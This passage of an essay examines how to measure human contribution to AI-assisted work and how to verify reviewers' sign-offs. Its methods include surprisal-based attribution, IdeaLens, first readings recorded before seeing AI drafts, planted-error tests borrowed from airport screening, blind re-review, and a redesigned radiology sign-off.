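If nobody kept a record, researchers can try to work out a person's contribution from the text. Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation*, start from how surprising a text is to a language model, which is higher when the model considers the text less probable. They measure this twice, once without the person's prompt and once with it:

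human contribution = (surprise without the prompt − surprise with the prompt) ÷ surprise without the prompt

If a poem scores 1,000 without the prompt and 300 with it, the prompt accounts for 700 of the 1,000, so the human contribution is 70%. Human judges agreed with the method about which of two texts had more human input in 96% of 1,500 pairs. However, Xie and colleagues had selected only pairs in which their measure differed by more than 0.1, which left out close cases. The formula also credits the person with everything in the prompt, even a plot she copied from another chatbot.

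Xie and colleagues have a version that does not need the prompt, and two later methods also work from the finished text. In *Value Over Language Model*, Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026) break an article into separate facts and have a model rebuild the article from them. They remove facts until the rebuilt article is no more surprising than one the model writes from the headline alone. The score is the share of facts they had to remove. The median score was 0.7 for human-written news articles and 0 for AI-written ones.

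This method measures how hard a text's content would be for a model to produce, not who produced it. A radiologist may examine an X-ray for ten minutes and correctly report clear lungs, but any model might have guessed the same thing. Sharma and colleagues make the same point about unoriginal human ideas, and say nobody should use the score as proof of authorship or to penalize a writer.

In *IdeaLens*, Rajendhran, Choi and colleagues (2026) tried to detect AI ideas directly. They reduced a million web documents to outlines, which removes most of the original wording, and trained a model to tell from the outline whether a human or an AI wrote the document. They then asked 17 computer scientists to write 50 stories from AI-generated outlines. IdeaLens flagged 68% of the stories as having AI ideas, while a leading detector of AI wording flagged 8%. When an AI did the writing, IdeaLens flagged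 95% of documents if a person had supplied only the topic, but 7% if a person had supplied a full outline.

IdeaLens is therefore fairly good at the case where memory did worst, when the AI supplies the idea and the person writes the words. But it missed about a third of the stories, and Rajendhran and colleagues say its results must not be used alone as conclusive evidence. They describe a dispute from August 2026, when a detector flagged a *Wall Street Journal* article by the investor Stanley Druckenmiller as entirely AI-generated. Druckenmiller replied, "Of course I used AI." The editor, Paul Gigot, said nobody could doubt that the article was Druckenmiller's genuine opinion. IdeaLens rated the ideas as 98% likely to be AI-generated. Even if that rating is right, it doesn't contradict Gigot, since a person can sincerely hold an opinion that an AI suggested.

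A chat log can show in more detail who contributed what. *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions* (Kim, Mindel and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that splits a conversation's goal into specific requirements, such as "include a rest stop after lunch", and traces whether the user or the AI introduced each one. It also looks for indirect influence, such as a question from the AI that leads the user to add a requirement. Across 638 real conversations, the AI accounted for only 11 to 26% of the work of shaping goals, but its share was larger for specific requirements than for overall aims.

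Ten people planned a trip with an AI and then looked at the tool's analysis of their conversation. After seeing it, they lowered their ratings of their own part in carrying out the work by an average of 1.8 points on a five-point scale. The tool may have corrected their view, or they may have shifted their ratings toward the numbers it displayed, as Kim and colleagues point out. Either way, if a signer sees such an analysis before making a claim, the analysis can't independently confirm that claim.

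Better evidence may not produce agreement about credit either. Kim and colleagues asked two graduate students to act as teaching assistants and use the tool to assess the same student's chat log. One would have cut the student's grade to 0, and the other would have left it at 100.

### Recording a judgment before the AI's

The best evidence for a claim about AI's influence on a decision is a record of what the person thought beforehand. A radiologist can enter a brief reading before seeing the software's draft, and a lawyer can write down what she thinks a case is worth before asking a chatbot. If the lawyer writes down $80,000, sees the chatbot's estimate of $45,000, and then advises her client to settle for $50,000, she has moved $30,000 toward the chatbot's estimate. She may have had other reasons to change her mind, but she can't honestly say that $50,000 was her view all along.

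The same note can support an authorship claim. A writer who lists her own arguments before opening a chatbot can later show that those arguments were hers.

In the heart-sound experiment, participants gave an answer before seeing the AI's advice, which made it possible to measure the AI's influence but did not help them resist bad advice. The sepsis experiment did not record initial answers, so it could not show whether a particular physician had moved toward the AI's plan.

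First answers take time, and people may give them carelessly if they know that help is coming. A radiologist who always types "normal" and waits for the draft will appear to have relied on it heavily. A hospital could save time by asking for a first reading in only a random tenth of cases. That would be enough to estimate the software's average influence, but the hospital could not check her account of the other cases against an earlier reading.

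### Planted errors

None of these records shows whether a reviewer would notice a mistake. Airports test this directly with threat image projection systems, which insert a stored X-ray image of a gun or bomb into the picture of a real passenger's bag. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* explains that when a screener spots the threat, the system immediately notifies her that it was a test. A screener whose monthly results fall below the standard has to take remedial training.

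The method needs many test images to measure one person's performance reliably. A 2025 analysis by Buser and colleagues covered 1.2 million planted images and 728 screeners over four years. About 100 images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, on a scale where 1 means a repeat test would rank the screeners in the same order, but only if the images were hard enough that screeners missed more than a tenth of them. By the standard formula, which the data followed, 50 images would give about 0.54 and 200 about 0.82. The results also predicted how screeners did in covert tests.

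A hospital could plant errors in AI-drafted reports in the same way, for example by deleting a fracture or changing "left" to "right". At one planted error per working day, reaching 100 per radiologist would take about five months. The results would support or undermine a radiologist's general claim that she checks drafts carefully, but would not establish whether she checked a particular patient's report. The type of error she misses could also suggest why she missed it. If she misses "left lung" on an image of the right lung, she may not be looking at all, but if she misses a faint nodule, she may have looked and failed to see it.

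Planted errors have to be realistic. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), screeners rated a sample of planted images, and about a third of the images showed visible flaws or unlikely scenes. Screeners could learn to spot those flaws without getting better at finding bombs. A hospital could instead reuse real AI mistakes that its radiologists had corrected, though that would leave out the mistakes everyone missed.

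The main drawback is the risk that a planted error affects a patient's care. The software would have to restore the correct text before another doctor could read the report, and someone would have to check that it did.

### A second look

Blind re-review avoids that danger because it uses real cases. A second radiologist reads a random sample of X-rays without seeing the AI's draft or the signed report. The hospital then compares the two reports and asks a third person to settle important differences. This can expose errors that appear in both the draft and the signed report.

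The sample has to be large if errors are rare. If a second reading of 100 reports finds no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3%. With 400 reports, the upper limit falls to about 0.75%, but the second readings would take 33 hours at five minutes each. Patients in the sample may also have received the wrong treatment before the second reading.

Blind re-review can also provide evidence of influence across many cases. Suppose the second readers find nodules in 30 of 400 X-rays, while the radiologists who saw the drafts reported them in only 20. The drafts may have led the radiologists to dismiss some nodules, or the second readers may tend to report more nodules. The hospital could distinguish between these explanations by randomly withholding the draft from the first radiologist in some cases.

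Asking a second person to confirm every decision can prevent harm, which is presumably why the EU AI Act will require two people to verify face matches separately. How much the second check helps depends on how independent the two people are. If each person misses 20 of every 100 errors and their mistakes are unrelated, four errors get past both. But if the second person trusts the first and catches a quarter of what the first missed, 15 get through.

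The second calculation is closer to what happened when the Chief Crown Prosecutor failed to notice that a cited case did not exist and a Kansas lawyer left the citations to the drafters. A second signature adds another person who accepts responsibility, but it is good evidence of a second review only if that person records a view before seeing the first person's. Even then, the AI's output may mislead both people in the same way.

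### Objections to recording people at work

A detailed log of someone's work can also be used for surveillance. Some of HaLLMark's users worried that readers would reduce their work to a percentage or use the record to criticize them. In a small survey by Zhu and colleagues, writers had a less favorable view of Humanly than the people who read its certificates did, and some were uneasy about the detailed recording.

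Davalos and Zhang propose that students should know in advance what the software logs, see the same timeline as their instructor, and be able to discuss any flag. They also want developers to check whether the software wrongly flags some groups more often, since people writing in a second language pause differently. Recording less than every keystroke would also help, and in the programming data, a snapshot every 15 to 45 seconds was enough to detect wholesale copying.

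People may also produce records for show, for example by leaving a file open until it reaches a minimum review time. Tests with planted errors are harder to fake, because the reviewer has to find the errors. They can still distort the work if the reviewer starts looking only for the kinds of error the tests include.

Most logs record clicks rather than thought, so a log can more easily show that a review didn't happen than that it did. A reviewer's first answer comes closer to recording thought, although it captures only her conclusion and not how she reached it.

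First readings take time, which is a good reason to require them only for some cases. If a radiologist reads 50 X-rays a day and a first reading takes a minute, requiring one for every case would add 50 minutes, while requiring one for a tenth of cases would add five. In an emergency, the hospital could skip the first reading and note that it did. Having a second person confirm every report might double the cost, so this check makes most sense where a mistake would be very serious.

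### Whether signing makes people more honest

Any of these systems would probably still end with a signature. In 2012, Lisa Shu and four colleagues reported in the journal *PNAS* that people answered more honestly if they signed a form at the top, before filling it in, than if they signed at the end. In one experiment, customers of a car insurer who signed at the top reported higher mileage, which could have raised their premiums. The idea was attractive because moving a signature line costs almost nothing.

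In 2020 the same five researchers and two others published six more experiments, including a larger repeat of one of the original laboratory studies, and found no benefit from signing first. In 2021 the blog Data Colada presented strong evidence that someone had fabricated the insurance data, and *PNAS* retracted the 2012 paper.

The retraction removes the best-known reason to think a better-placed signature would make attestations more accurate. It doesn't show that signing has no effect on honesty, because these studies mainly concerned where people sign.

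### A redesigned sign-off

A hospital could apply these methods when a radiologist edits an AI draft and signs "I have reviewed this report". The table lists narrower statements to replace that one. The hospital would make the last two statements about its radiologists as a group, because no single report could support them.

| Statement | Record that could contradict it | What is untested |
|---|---|---|
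| "I looked at today's X-ray and the one from March before signing." | Times when the viewer displayed each image | Whether the narrower wording makes her look more carefully |
| "I changed the heart finding and added the rib fracture. The other wording is the draft's." | Saved copies of the draft and the final report | Whether other doctors would find this useful |
| "Before I saw the draft, I noted a possible nodule. I left it out of the final report." (random tenth of cases) | Time-stamped first reading | Whether taking first readings in some cases changes how she reads the others |
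| "I take responsibility for this report." | None, because it is an undertaking; the login identifies her | Whether it makes her check more carefully |
| "Our radiologists caught 82 of 100 planted errors this quarter." | Log of the planted errors and the signed reports | Whether the airport method works for AI-drafted reports |
| "Blind re-review of 400 reports found six serious errors." | The second readers' reports and the third reader's rulings | Whether the hospital would find enough errors to justify the cost |

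The software would write the second statement by comparing the two texts, and she would only confirm it. This would be easy to do because the radiology system that Huang and colleagues studied already stores both versions and the timings. Even if she confirmed the statement without reading it, it would still be right about the wording. But it would not show whether she had noticed the enlarged heart before she read about it in the draft.

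The third statement replaces any claim that the draft did not influence her. In it, she reports only that she noted a nodule and later left it out. If the patient turns out to have cancer, an investigator can ask why she changed her mind, and should treat her explanation with the caution the experiments suggest. In the other 90% of cases, she would make no claim about influence.

When someone's statement contradicts the record, they should have a chance to explain before being penalized. If the image viewer never displayed the March X-ray, she may have signed without looking, or she may have looked at it on a colleague's screen. She should be able to see the record and correct it, and an auditor should be able to see both the original and the corrected version.

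Nobody appears to have tested this combination. A hospital could test it by randomly assigning half its radiologists to the new sign-off and half to the old one, planting the same errors in both groups' drafts, and comparing how many errors each group catches and how long its reports take. To reliably detect an increase from 60% to 70% in the share of errors caught, the hospital would need about 350 planted errors in each group, and probably more, because results from the same radiologist tend to be correlated.
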